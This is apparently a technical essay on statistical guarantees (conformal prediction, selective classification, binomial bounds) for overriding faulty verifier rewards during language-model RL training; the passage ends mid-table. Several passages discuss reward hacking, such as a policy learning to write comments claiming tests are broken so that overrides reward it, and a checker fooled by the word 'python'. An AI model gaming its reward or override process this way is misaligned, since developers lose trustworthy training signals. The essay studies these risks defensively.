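# Conformal and selective-prediction guarantees for automated override decisions in training

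## What an override in training is and what a guarantee would promise

Developers train a language model against an objective that a computer can evaluate, such as a reward, a test suite or a loss. This *specified objective* stands in for what the designer wanted it to bring about, the *designer intent*. Sometimes the two imply different ratings of the same output, which is a *departure*. A training process that detects a departure could replace the specified objective's rating with the one it infers from designer intent. This replacement is an *override*, and it can also be wrong. Selective classification and conformal prediction are statistical methods that use a finite set of labelled cases to bound how often an automated decision is wrong, without modelling how the data arise. Whether they can do this for overrides depends on what the decision involves and exactly what the bound guarantees.

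### How a reward changes a model

A *policy* is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. Reinforcement learning draws samples from that distribution, scores them, and shifts the distribution toward the samples that scored well. Each scored sample is a *rollout*. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a standard method for mathematics and programming, a program called a verifier assigns the score. It compares a final answer with the reference answer, or runs generated code against unit tests (short programs that check a function's output on chosen inputs), and returns 1 or 0.

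Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, describe the usual way to turn these scores into learning, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy produces G rollouts for one prompt, with rewards r₁ to r_G, and each rollout receives an "advantage":

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

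Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A *policy update* then changes the model's parameters to make rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If two rollouts out of eight pass, each passing rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

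### Overriding a verdict

Suppose the prompt asks for a function that returns the median of a list, and the reward is 1 if the function passes five unit tests. Four of the tests use lists of odd length. The fifth uses the list 1, 2, 3, 4, and its author wrote 2 as the expected answer, although the median is 2.5. A program that sorts the list and returns the lower of the two middle numbers passes all five tests, yet it gives wrong medians for most lists of even length. A correct program returns 2.5 on the fifth test and fails. If the designer wanted ordinary medians, the reward departs from that intent in both rollouts.

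A *downward override* changes a reward from 1 to 0, as with the first program, and an *upward override* changes it from 0 to 1, as with the second. To decide whether to override, the process needs an *evidence score*, a number that measures how strongly a case appears to be a departure. The score might come from a second test suite or from another model that compares the code with the prompt. The process overrides the reward if the score is above a threshold. Otherwise it abstains, which leaves the test result in place or passes the case to a person.

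Because GRPO compares rollouts within a group, one override changes the credit of all of them. In the group with two passes, a downward override takes one passing rollout from +1.73 to −0.38 and raises the other to +2.65. An upward override of a failing rollout takes it from −0.58 to +1.29. The effect is largest where all eight rollouts failed. That prompt would have contributed nothing to the update, but a single upward override gives one program a credit of +2.65 and makes it the only one the update reinforces.

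Faulty test suites are common. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers expanded the tests of HumanEval, a benchmark of Python problems, 80-fold, measured success rates fell by as much as 28.9%. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes wrong solutions that pass the tests and read as honest attempts. Tests can also reject correct solutions. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined tests that language models had written to repair weak suites and found 61.9% of them defective. Faults included a wrong import path and an assertion that inverted the function's documented behaviour, and most of the repair tests rejected the known correct solution.

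On MBPP, another Python benchmark, an override that withdrew credit whenever better tests rejected a program the original tests had accepted would be wrong about half the time. Gupta and Joshi's survey reports that the original tests accept 15.3% of the programs that an extended suite rejects, but on inspection only about half of those accepted programs were actually wrong.

Wrong downward and upward overrides probably do unequal harm. A wrong downward override punishes good code, and Gupta and Joshi find that wrongful rejections mostly reduce the learning signal. A wrong upward override rewards bad code, which is worse if the policy can learn to trigger it. In an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues that the survey summarises, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. These findings concern verifiers, so applying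 them to overrides is an inference, but the mechanism looks the same. If a comment in the code saying that the fifth test is broken raises the evidence score, training will produce more such comments. Abstention also has a drawback, since it continues to reward the lower-middle program.

### Precedents for acting on intent

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that a robot should treat its written reward as evidence about the true one. In their example an engineer writes a reward for a robot that must reach a target and prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava. In the lava-free environment she had in mind, a reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour as the one she wrote, so the robot should consider both equally likely. The underlying assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that lead to truly good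 behaviour in the training environment:

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w\*ᵀφ(ξ)])

The written reward has weights w̃, the true reward has weights w\*, and M̃ is the training environment. The expectation is over the routes ξ the robot would take in M̃ under the written reward, φ(ξ) counts the features of a route, and β measures how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule inverts this to give a probability distribution over true rewards. The robot then samples candidate rewards from it and plans for the worst case among them. In simulated grid worlds, the robot reliably avoided lava when it could observe terrain types directly, but did less well when the reward depended on the output of a terrain classifier.

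Read this way, the four odd-length tests are evidence about the inputs their author was thinking of, and they leave open how the code should handle even-length lists. The fifth test fits this reading less well, because its author did consider the case and got it wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note several limits of their approach: a cautious robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones, the starting distribution must give weight to something close to the true reward, and the model of designer error is simple. The robot's confidence is only as reliable as those modelling choices. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) later relaxes one of them. Its method doesn't need a full prior over rewards, and uses people's preferences to learn a correction to add to the written reward.

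Courts in some US states face a similar choice over wills. Minnesota Statutes' *Reformation to Correct Mistakes* (2025) lets a court change the terms of a will or similar instrument to match its maker's intention, even if the wording is unambiguous, and the Maine Legislature's *Reformation to correct mistakes* has the same wording. Both require "clear and convincing evidence" of what the maker intended and also that a mistake of fact or law affected the terms. The second requirement applies well to training. Some applications need the lower of the two middle numbers, so showing that the designer asked for a median is not enough to show that the fifth test is a mistake. However, the legal standard sets no numerical limit on wrong corrections.

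### A system that corrects and abstains

*VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a working system that corrects a training signal when it has evidence for the correction and otherwise keeps the original signal. It trains agents on tasks that take many steps, such as heating an egg in a simulated kitchen and putting it on the countertop. Plain GRPO penalizes every action in a failed attempt. VICT splits the program that judges the final outcome into separate checks (the right object, heated, in the right place) and searches the log for the action that satisfied or broke each one. An agent that finds the egg but puts it in the wrong place keeps some credit for finding it. Each action's final advantage is the base advantage plus a scaled correction, which the system clips to limit its size.

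Where the evidence is missing or ambiguous, the correction is zero and the base advantage is left unchanged. Abstention rates ranged from 8.1% on household tasks to 15.8% on airline-service tasks. With a 7-billion-parameter model, success on the household tasks rose from 77.6% under plain GRPO to 93.7%. When the researchers shuffled the links between actions and checks, success fell to 79.4%, so the gain depends on assigning credit to the right actions.

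VICT is only part of an override, because it keeps the final verdict. It could redistribute credit within a failed attempt but would never turn the correct median program's 0 into a 1. Li and colleagues prove a property they call eligibility soundness, which means that every nonzero correction has passed the system's own checks. For example, the separate checks must reproduce the verifier's score, and the log must contain a link from the action to the check. A correction can meet all of these conditions and still be wrong. They acknowledge that faulty links can survive their tests and that redundant actions can receive credit, but they give no guarantee that limits how often this happens.

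### What a guarantee would promise

Any such limit needs labels from outside the training run. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proved that one cannot tell from even a complete record of prompts, rollouts and verifier rewards whether any accepted rollout is wrong. If the verifier is fixed and only the facts about which accepted programs are correct change, every reward, gradient and update stays the same, so a monitor that sees only the record raises its alarm equally often whether or not errors exist. The proof assumes a verifier that never rejects a correct answer, but the same reasoning covers wrongly rejected programs. A reviewer who checks the code against the prompt adds new information, but how often that reviewer is right is then an open question.

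A *calibration set* is a set of held-out cases used to choose the threshold empirically. Each case is labeled according to whether an override would have been right. For coding tasks, a programmer might take 500 rollouts, compare each program with its prompt, and record whether the tests' verdict was correct. The process then computes evidence scores for the same rollouts and picks a threshold that would have let few wrong overrides through.

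The guarantee would be roughly that the process wrongly overrides the next case with probability at most α, a tolerated level fixed in advance. (Several error rates fit this description, with different denominators.) Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the standard account of such bounds, and Kuchibhotla (2020), in *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests*, stresses the two properties that make them attractive. They are *distribution-free*, meaning they hold whatever probability distribution produced the cases, and *finite-sample*, meaning they hold for the number of labelled cases available, not only in the limit of infinite data. The bound still holds if the evidence score is poor, but the process then catches few departures at the permitted error level. The guarantee is an average over cases and calibration sets,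 so it gives no assurance about any particular program.

These methods assume *exchangeability*, the property that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally probable, instead of assuming a model of the data. For example, suppose the tests were right on three rollouts, two in the calibration set and one new, so that any override would be a mistake. Their evidence scores are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, in some order. Under exchangeability, each of the six possible orders has probability 1/6, and the new rollout has the 0.9 in two of them. If the process overrides only when the new score is above the higher of the two calibration scores, it errs in those two orders, so its probability of error is 1/3. This probability depends only on the ranks of the scores, not their sizes. With 99 calibration cases on which the tests were right, a threshold at the highest score gives an error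 probability of 1/100, and a threshold at the fifth-highest gives 5/100. Ties can lower these probabilities but cannot raise them.

Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) illustrates the difference with an example in which someone chooses at random between a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands tails 90% of the time, then tosses the chosen coin twice. The tosses are not independent, because the first gives information about the second, but they are exchangeable, because heads then tails is as probable as tails then heads. Training can violate even this weaker condition, because each policy update changes the source of new rollouts while the calibration set stays the same.

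### How close published work comes

As of December 2026, no known published work applies conformal or selective-classification bounds to the decision to override a training objective. The theorems are established, but using them for overrides is an extrapolation whose assumptions need their own justification.

Researchers have used conformal calibration during training for decisions other than overrides. *C-GRPO* (2026) uses it to decide when to stop sampling rollouts for a prompt. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) use it in *Conformal Prediction-Enabled Sequence-level Policy Optimization for Reasoning Language Models* to set the clipping limits that restrain each policy update. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) is slightly closer to an override because it labels the estimated rewards of an agent's individual steps as success or failure with bounded error rates, but it does so to interpret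 the agent. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) controls the risk when a trained model chooses between acting and abstaining. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) uses an override, but at deployment. Its robot system replaces the user's instruction with its own wording only above a conformal threshold, which limits how often it replaces an instruction that would have worked better.

Other work corrects for a verifier's errors without judging individual rollouts. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, adjust the policy update for the verifier's overall rates of wrongful acceptance and rejection. Gupta and Joshi note that one of these corrections failed on wrong labels that followed the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates.

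The closest work is *Audit-First VAPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). For each proposed training update, its system accepts the update, consults a second verifier, or abstains. Held-back labels yield a finite-sample bound on the share of admitted updates that point the wrong way. With a small language model on school mathematics problems, the measured share was about 7%, against a target of 8%. The system admitted 41% of updates, and accuracy reached 74.1%, compared with 70.5% when it admitted everything. Any change in the verifier or in the policy that generates the rollouts requires a new certificate. But the system can only admit or withhold updates. On the median task, it could keep the lower-middle program from being reinforced, whereas a downward override would count that program as a failure. The correct program that the tests rejected would at best avoid a penalty and would still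 receive no reward.

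## Four error rates and the choice between them

About 7% of the updates that Hu and colleagues' system admitted pointed the wrong way. Because the system admitted fewer than half of the updates it considered, these mistakes were only about 3% of the total. A developer who asks for "at most 5% errors" would accept the system if the rate is measured over all updates considered but reject it if the rate is measured over admitted updates, so a guarantee for overrides has to specify its denominator.

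### The four rates

Let N be the number of rollouts and D the number of departures among them. The other S = N − D are *sound* cases, in which the specified objective already gives the verdict the designer would want. The process correctly overrides C of the departures and wrongly overrides W of the sound cases. (If rewards are only 0 or 1, overriding a departure always gives the right verdict, because only one other verdict exists. With graded rewards, the process could spot a real departure and still put another wrong score in its place.)

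Suppose a training run produces 10,000 rollouts, of which 200 are departures. The process overrides 160 of the departures and 98 of the 9,800 sound rollouts.

| Rate | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Joint error rate | W / N | 98 / 10,000 = 0.98% |
| False-override rate | W / S | 98 / 9,800 = 1% |
| Selective risk | W / (W + C) | 98 / 258 = 38% |
| Miss rate | (D − C) / D | 40 / 200 = 20% |

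A developer could truthfully report that this process wrongly overrides fewer than 1% of rollouts, even though more than a third of its overrides are mistakes.

A bound on the false-override rate or on selective risk also bounds the joint error rate, because wrong overrides cannot be a larger share of all rollouts than they are of sound cases or of overrides. A low joint error rate does not guarantee that either of the other two is low. A process that makes 98 overrides, all of them wrong, has the same joint error rate and false-override rate as the one in the table, but its selective risk is 100%. A low selective risk does not guarantee a low false-override rate either. If 9,000 of the 10,000 rollouts were departures and the process overrode everything, its selective risk would be 10% and its false-override rate 100%. A process that never overrides anything makes no wrong overrides, but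 it misses every departure.

Selective risk depends on how common departures are. Write π for the share of rollouts that are departures, f for the false-override rate and m for the miss rate. Then:

selective risk = (1 − π)f / [(1 − π)f + π(1 − m)]

With the same f and m but only 50 departures in 10,000 rollouts, the process would catch 40 departures and wrongly override about 100 other rollouts, a selective risk of 71%. Repairing most of the faulty tests without changing the override threshold could therefore increase the share of overrides that are wrong.

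Lawyers call confusing these two rates the prosecutor's fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the example of a blood test that matches 5% of people who did not leave the blood at the scene. If a defendant had a 1% chance of being the source before the test, a match raises that chance to about 17%, so about 83% of such matches are wrong. The fallacy is to conclude from the 5% that a matching defendant is 95% likely to be the source. The 5% corresponds to a false-override rate and the 83% to selective risk.

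To keep selective risk at or below a limit r, the false-override rate must satisfy:

f ≤ [r / (1 − r)] × [π(1 − m) / (1 − π)]

For a limit of 25% with the same 160 catches, f can be at most about 0.54%, which means 53 wrong overrides instead of 98. Reducing wrong overrides that far without losing catches takes a better evidence score. Raising the threshold on the existing score would probably lose some catches, which lowers the maximum f further. With 120 catches, the limit allows only 40 wrong overrides, a rate of 0.41%. Selective classification bounds selective risk directly, so it doesn't need this conversion.

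### Which rate "clear and convincing" restricts

The statutes on correcting wills require clear and convincing evidence without giving a number, but researchers have asked judges for one. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports a survey of 124 US judges, nearly all from state trial courts. On average, they put "clear and convincing" at 73.4% (with a standard deviation of 10.6 points), the ordinary civil standard, preponderance of the evidence, at 54.4%, and "beyond a reasonable doubt" at 90.1%. *Toward a General Theory of Standards of Proof* (Vars, 2010) cites an earlier survey of 170 federal judges. The mean, median and most common answer for "clear and convincing" were all 75%, although 65% of the judges chose another figure.

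On this reading, a court should accept a claim only if its probability, given the evidence, is at least about 0.75. Similarly, an override would require a probability of at least 0.75 that the case is a departure, given its evidence score. If those probabilities are accurate, at most 25% of overrides are expected to be wrong, so the standard limits selective risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same inference for trials, where a threshold of 0.9 means that at most 10% of decisions against defendants are expected to be mistaken. Although the process in the table has a 1% false-override rate, only 62% of its overrides are right, which would meet the judges' figure for preponderance but not for clear and convincing evidence.

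The 25% limit is a reasonable illustration, not a legal rule. Many judges object to using any number, and one dissenting opinion called the attempt to quantify proof a search for "fool's gold". *Irresolute Testators, Clear and Convincing Wills Law* notes that the standard covers both the mistake and the true intent, which raises the question of whether 75% applies to each or to both together. If each had probability 0.75 and the two were independent, both would hold with probability only 0.56. A calibration label that records whether the whole override would have been right avoids this problem because it covers both elements.

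Vars's analysis also suggests that 0.75 is the right threshold if a wrong override does three times as much harm as a right one does good. In general, if a wrong override does harm L and a right one does good G, overriding is worthwhile when the probability of a departure exceeds L / (L + G). For challenges to wills on grounds of mental incapacity, Vars's estimates give a threshold of 0.69, largely because the default inheritance rules, which apply when a court throws out a will, match what people wanted in only 20% to 31% of cases. Wrong upward overrides are more harmful, so they may deserve a stricter limit. But the threshold alone doesn't determine the ratio of wrong overrides to missed departures, which also depends on how the probabilities are spread across cases.

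### Bounds on average and bounds with high probability

A guarantee can hold on average over calibration sets but fail for the one set a developer has. For example, a threshold at the highest of 99 sound calibration scores keeps the false-override rate to 1% only on average. If the set contains no high scores, the threshold is too low, and the process overrides more than 1% of sound rollouts until someone recalibrates it.

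*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) shows how to calculate this risk. In the example, the true false-override rate exceeds a value E only if all 99 scores fall below the level that a share E of sound cases exceed. If no scores are tied, this happens with probability (1 − E)⁹⁹. That is about 5% for E = 3% and 37% for E = 1%, so more than a third of calibration sets would leave the developer with a true rate above the advertised 1%.

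A *high-probability bound* limits how often this happens. It holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, where δ is a small number chosen in advance. In Vovk's general result, n is the number of calibration cases and ε the average error level used to set the threshold. The true error rate is at most E with probability 1 − δ if:

P(Binomial(n, E) ≤ ⌊ε(n + 1) − 1⌋) ≤ δ

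The brackets mean rounding down. Vovk also gives a simpler formula, E = ε + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), but it is crude for samples this small. With 99 cases, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, it gives a bound of 13%, while the binomial version gives 3%. A developer using the binomial version, with the threshold still at the highest score, needs 299 sound calibration cases to get a false-override rate below 1% with 95% probability. Meeting the 0.54% ceiling takes about 550.

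High-probability bounds seem the better choice for training, because one threshold may govern thousands of overrides, and a threshold set from an unlucky calibration sample would affect all of them. *Shrinkage through multiple identifiability* (2026) gives a similar reason in a different statistical setting: an analyst sees only one realization of the data. High-probability bounds also require a stronger assumption, since Vovk proves them for independent draws from a single distribution but proves the average bound for exchangeable cases. Eight rollouts that share a prompt and a faulty test are not independent, so 299 calibration cases should probably come from 299 different prompts.

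### Average and per-case guarantees

Even with a good calibration set, the false-override rate is an average over cases, so it can be low overall but high for a particular group. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. Similarly, suppose 196 of the 9,800 sound cases come from applications that really need the lower of the two middle numbers as the median. If the process overrides 98 of these and no other sound case, its false-override rate is 1% overall but 50% for this group.

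Vovk proves that, without assumptions about the data, no useful method can provide a guarantee for every individual case. For a method that outputs a set of possible labels, per-case validity at level 1 − ε means that, for every data distribution and almost every case x, the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε given x. Vovk shows that any method with this property must include each possible label, right or wrong, with probability at least 1 − ε at almost every case that has zero probability of recurring exactly.

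The proof starts with any data distribution and changes the labels in a tiny region around x. A finite calibration set will almost never contain a case from that region, so the method behaves almost exactly as before. But the guarantee must hold for the altered distribution too, so the method has to allow for the altered label. Barber and colleagues explain that when the outcome is a number instead of a label, the same reasoning implies that prediction intervals must have infinite expected length.

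For overrides the two labels are "departure" and "sound", and the process overrides when it can exclude "sound". Under a 5% per-case guarantee, it could override any given case with probability at most 5%, however strong the evidence. It would therefore miss at least 95% of departures, which is no better than overriding 5% of cases at random. Vovk's theorem has an exception for cases that recur, since a large calibration set can contain many copies of them. Programs are finite strings, so each one has some chance of recurring, but for most long programs the chance is far too small to help.

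Certifying a probability for each case is no easier. A developer might want a confidence interval showing that a particular rollout is a departure with probability near 0.75. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, finds that such intervals cannot be precise, even if they only have to be right for 95% of cases on average. If every case had a true probability of exactly 0.75, the average interval length under Barber's formula would be at least 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, and extra data would not reduce that minimum. A developer can achieve a weaker property, that about 75% of all the cases with a score of 0.75 are departures.

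Guarantees for groups fall between guarantees for the overall average and guarantees for each single case. Covering every possible group above a certain size is too ambitious. A 0.1% bound on the error rate across all sound cases implies a 1% bound in every group that makes up at least a tenth of them, because a group's errors cannot exceed the total. Barber and colleagues prove that, for numerical predictions, essentially no method does better than tightening the overall bound this way.

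Choosing the groups in advance makes the problem manageable. Vovk's version sorts cases into separate categories and compares each new case only with calibration cases in its own category. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, allow any finite list of groups, including overlapping ones. For a list of k groups and n calibration cases, their non-randomized method has a coverage rate in each group G that satisfies:

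1 − α ≤ coverage in G ≤ 1 − α + k / [(n + 1) P(G)]

Here P(G) is the group's share of cases. If the method is calibrated only on sound cases, and "coverage" means that the process leaves a sound case alone, the guarantee bounds the false-override rate within each group by α. The last term measures how much more cautious than necessary the method might be. If there are ten groups, the smallest contains 5% of sound cases, and α = 5%, a calibration set of 5,000 cases puts the smallest group's false-override rate between about 1% and 5%. With 500 cases, the lower end falls to zero, so the method might never override a sound case in that group but might also miss most of its departures.

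A developer could use such a list to bound upward and downward overrides separately, or to protect prompts with unusual conventions, but it would not protect a group that nobody thought to include.

### The single-case objection

A lawyer might object that this misses the point of a standard of proof, which concerns whether the evidence establishes this claim about this person. In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), on ending parents' rights to their children, the U.S. Supreme Court described the clear and convincing standard as conveying a "level of subjective certainty" to whoever decides the facts. Philosophers have strengthened the objection with hypothetical cases. In one, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard kill a guard, and no evidence shows which one didn't take part. Each prisoner is guilty with probability 0.99, yet most people think this isn't enough to convict any of them.

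An override process could rely on the same sort of evidence. Suppose an audit of 100 rejected programs finds that the tests were wrong about 80 of them, but only the total is kept. Overriding all 100 rejections has a selective risk of 20%, within the 25% limit, even though there is no evidence of which 80 were wrongly rejected.

A bound on selective risk is weaker than the legal standard, as the objection says. Vars's simplest model spreads cases evenly over all probabilities from 0 to 1. In that model, 12.5% of accepted claims are wrong if courts accept every claim above 0.75, and 25% are wrong if they accept every claim above 0.5. A process could therefore meet a 25% limit on selective risk even though many of its overrides are only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

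The objection's moral force applies less clearly to rollouts. A wrongly convicted prisoner suffers an injustice that a correct verdict on someone else does not repair. A rollout has no comparable claim, and the designer cares about the combined effect of many overrides on the policy, for which an average is a more natural measure. The average can still mislead if the mistakes share a pattern, because the policy may learn it, whereas random mistakes would partly cancel out. This is a reason to want guarantees for groups, even without any duty to individual rollouts.

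Defenders of probability in law also reply that all evidence places a person in some class, such as people whom a confident eyewitness has identified. The difficulty is choosing the class. The correct median program belongs to the class of programs that fail exactly one test, and perhaps also to the class of programs with a comment complaining about the tests. Overrides may be far less reliable in the second class. Gibbs and colleagues' method can cover both classes at once, but their overlap must be listed as a separate class to be covered too.

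Gardiner's *The Reasonable and the Relevant* proposes replacing numerical thresholds for proof with a requirement to rule out the relevant ways the claim could be false. For the fifth median test, one of these is that the application needs the lower middle number. A process could therefore override only if it finds no such requirement in the prompt and the estimated probability is at least 0.75. The statistical bounds on how often the whole procedure goes wrong would still apply, because they don't depend on how the process arrives at its evidence score, but the case for any particular override would rest on the checks.

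## Selective classification: bounding the share of overrides that are wrong

A rule that overrides whenever the probability of a departure is at least 0.75 needs accurate probabilities. Most evidence scores only provide a ranking. A rollout that scores 0.9 is more likely to be a departure than one that scores 0.8, but its probability of being one may not be 90%. Methods from selective classification, the study of classifiers that can decline to answer, can use such a ranking and a set of labelled cases to choose a threshold for overriding.

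### Chow's rule and the risk-coverage trade-off

The field starts from a rule analysed in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which assumes that the probabilities are known. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the rule's general form: the classifier answers if its expected loss on the case is below the loss from declining. Suppose a wrong override has a loss of 1, a right one 0 and an abstention 0.25. The process then overrides when the probability of a mistake is below 0.25, which is the same as requiring the probability of being right to exceed the earlier threshold of 0.75.

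With two possible answers, the rule has two cut-offs. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets them using c, the penalty for declining to answer. The classifier answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 1 − c, answers "no" when it is below c, and declines in between. At c = 0.25, a training process would override the test result when the probability is above 0.75, confirm it when the probability is below 0.25, and send the remaining cases to a person.

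This rule can often miss its target when a model's own confidence is used as the probability. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, had language models judge which of two summaries people would prefer. When they accepted only the verdicts GPT-4 gave with a stated confidence above 0.9, agreement with people reached the 90% target in 42% of 1,000 random splits of the data. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026), the same method never reached an 85% target on two of the four datasets.

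In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) describe a selective classifier by its coverage, the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk, the error rate on those cases. Plotting the two gives a risk-coverage curve. For overrides, coverage is the override rate, and only a very small part of the curve is useful. An image classifier that answers every case may be wrong 6% of the time, but in the earlier example, with 200 departures in 10,000 rollouts, overriding every rollout would be wrong 98% of the time. If selective risk is limited to 25%, even a perfect detector could override at most 266 of those rollouts, or 2.7%.

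Franc and colleagues prove that a threshold on the probability of error is the best policy for three goals: minimizing total cost, maximizing coverage within a risk limit, and minimizing risk at a required coverage. Cases exactly at the threshold may need to be decided at random. A score therefore only has to rank cases by their probability of error. Under a risk limit, the best threshold can accept some cases whose individual risk is above the limit, because safer cases offset them.

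A limit of zero wrong overrides is usually unrealistic. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that a learner can guarantee no mistakes and still answer most cases if one of a finite set of candidate rules is perfect and the sample is large enough. With infinitely many candidates, such as all linear classifiers, the learner must decline every case under some data distributions to keep that guarantee.

### How many labels one threshold needs

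Suppose a developer fixes a threshold in advance, and a reviewer then labels n overrides above it and finds that all of them were right. If the true selective risk were higher than a limit r, the probability of this result would be less than (1 − r)ⁿ. The developer can therefore claim a risk of at most r with confidence 1 − δ if (1 − r)ⁿ ≤ δ. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − r), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

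n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − r)

At 95% confidence, ln(δ) is −2.996. For a 25% limit, ln(1 − r) is −0.288, so n must be at least 2.996/0.288 = 10.4, which rounds up to 11 labelled overrides. The minimum rises to 59 for a 5% limit and 299 for a 1% limit.

If e of the n overrides were wrong, the upper limit on the true selective risk is the value b that solves:

Σ (from j = 0 to e) C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

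The left side is the probability of seeing e or fewer mistakes if the true risk is b. The solution is the exact binomial, or Clopper–Pearson, upper limit. For one mistake in 60 overrides, the equation is (1 − b)⁶⁰ + 60b(1 − b)⁵⁹ = 0.05, and b is about 7.7%, although the observed rate is only 1.7%. With no mistakes in 60, b would be 4.9%, so a single wrong override can raise the bound above a 5% limit.

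The table gives the number of labelled overrides each limit needs at 95% confidence.

| Limit on selective risk | None wrong | One wrong | Two wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11 | 18 | 23 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A developer should plan for some mistakes. Nine wrong overrides in 60, or 15%, just meet the 25% limit, while ten do not.

Only overrides enter these counts, so most labels on randomly chosen rollouts would go unused. At the earlier example's rate of 258 overrides per 10,000 rollouts, a random sample of 500 would contain about 13 overrides. It is more efficient to score many rollouts and have the reviewer label only those above the lowest threshold under consideration, since the rest would not be overridden at any candidate threshold. Getting 60 labelled overrides this way means scoring about 2,300 rollouts, ideally from different prompts to keep them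 independent. This method doesn't work for the miss rate, which depends on departures that scored too low to be overridden.

### Searching for a threshold

Developers rarely know a good threshold in advance, and trying several on the same labels increases the chance that one looks good by luck. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025), on language models that process data, shows that if developers pick the lowest threshold that seems to pass, the bound on the chance of missing a precision target grows with the number of candidates. Jung and colleagues tested a simpler method, choosing the lowest threshold at which observed disagreement was below 10%. With GPT-4 as the judge, it met the target in 47.5% of splits.

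Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced an algorithm that corrects for the search, called selection with guaranteed risk. Applied to overrides, it works as follows:

1. Sort the m labelled cases by evidence score.
2. Take the score of the middle case as a trial threshold, and count the overrides and wrong overrides at or above it.
3. Compute the exact binomial limit with δ / ⌈log₂ m⌉ in place of δ, where the brackets mean rounding up.
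4. If the limit is below the target, try a lower threshold, halfway through the remaining cases on that side. Otherwise try a higher one.
5. Repeat for ⌈log₂ m⌉ steps, then return the last threshold and its limit.

The division by ⌈log₂ m⌉ comes from a *union bound*. If each of k tests fails with probability at most δ/k, the chance that any of them fails is at most δ. With 500 labelled cases the search takes nine steps, so each test is allowed a failure probability of about 0.56% instead of 5%. Guaranteeing that at most 25% of overrides are wrong then takes 19 error-free overrides instead of 11.

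Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with a network that was right 93.5% of the time. They used about 5,000 labelled images and required 99.9% confidence. With a target error rate of 1%, the resulting classifier classified 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies the same algorithm to identifying molecules from mass spectra.

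The search can end on a threshold whose limit is above the target, so a developer must check the returned limit before using the threshold. The published proof sketch also seems to have a gap, because it treats each trial threshold as fixed although the labels determine which one the search tries next. This probably matters little if selective risk falls steadily as the threshold rises. With evidence scores for overrides, it may not, since the highest scores could belong to programs whose comments contain false complaints about the tests.

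Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, avoids the problem by choosing up to 20 positions in the ranking before seeing any labels, then dividing δ by the number of positions. Each test counts only the cases strictly above the chosen position. Given the score at that position, the cases above it are independent draws, so the number of mistakes has exactly the binomial distribution used to calculate the limit.

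### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. For each candidate threshold, the hypothesis to reject is that its selective risk is above r. If n_j labelled overrides lie above threshold j and e_j of them are wrong, the p-value is:

p_j = P(Binomial(n_j, r) ≤ e_j)

A small p-value means that observing so few mistakes would be unlikely if the true risk were above r. Any method that limits the chance of any false rejection to δ can then select the acceptable thresholds.

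The simplest correction is Bonferroni, which accepts a threshold only if its p-value is at most δ divided by the number of candidates. For 20 candidates and δ = 5%, each p-value must be at most 0.25%. Because 0.0025 is 0.05 squared, the number of error-free overrides needed doubles before rounding, to 21 for a 25% limit, 117 for 5% and 597 for 1%. With one mistake in 60 overrides, the lowest limit that can be guaranteed rises from 7.7% to 12.9%.

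*Fixed-sequence testing* avoids this problem. The developer orders the thresholds before seeing the calibration labels, normally from strictest to loosest, tests each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. To accept any bad threshold, the procedure must first accept the earliest bad one in the order, which happens with probability at most δ. This holds even if the true risk goes up and down along the sequence.

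Here is an invented example with a 25% limit and δ = 5%:

| Threshold | Labelled overrides | Wrong | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 12 | 0 | 0.032 |
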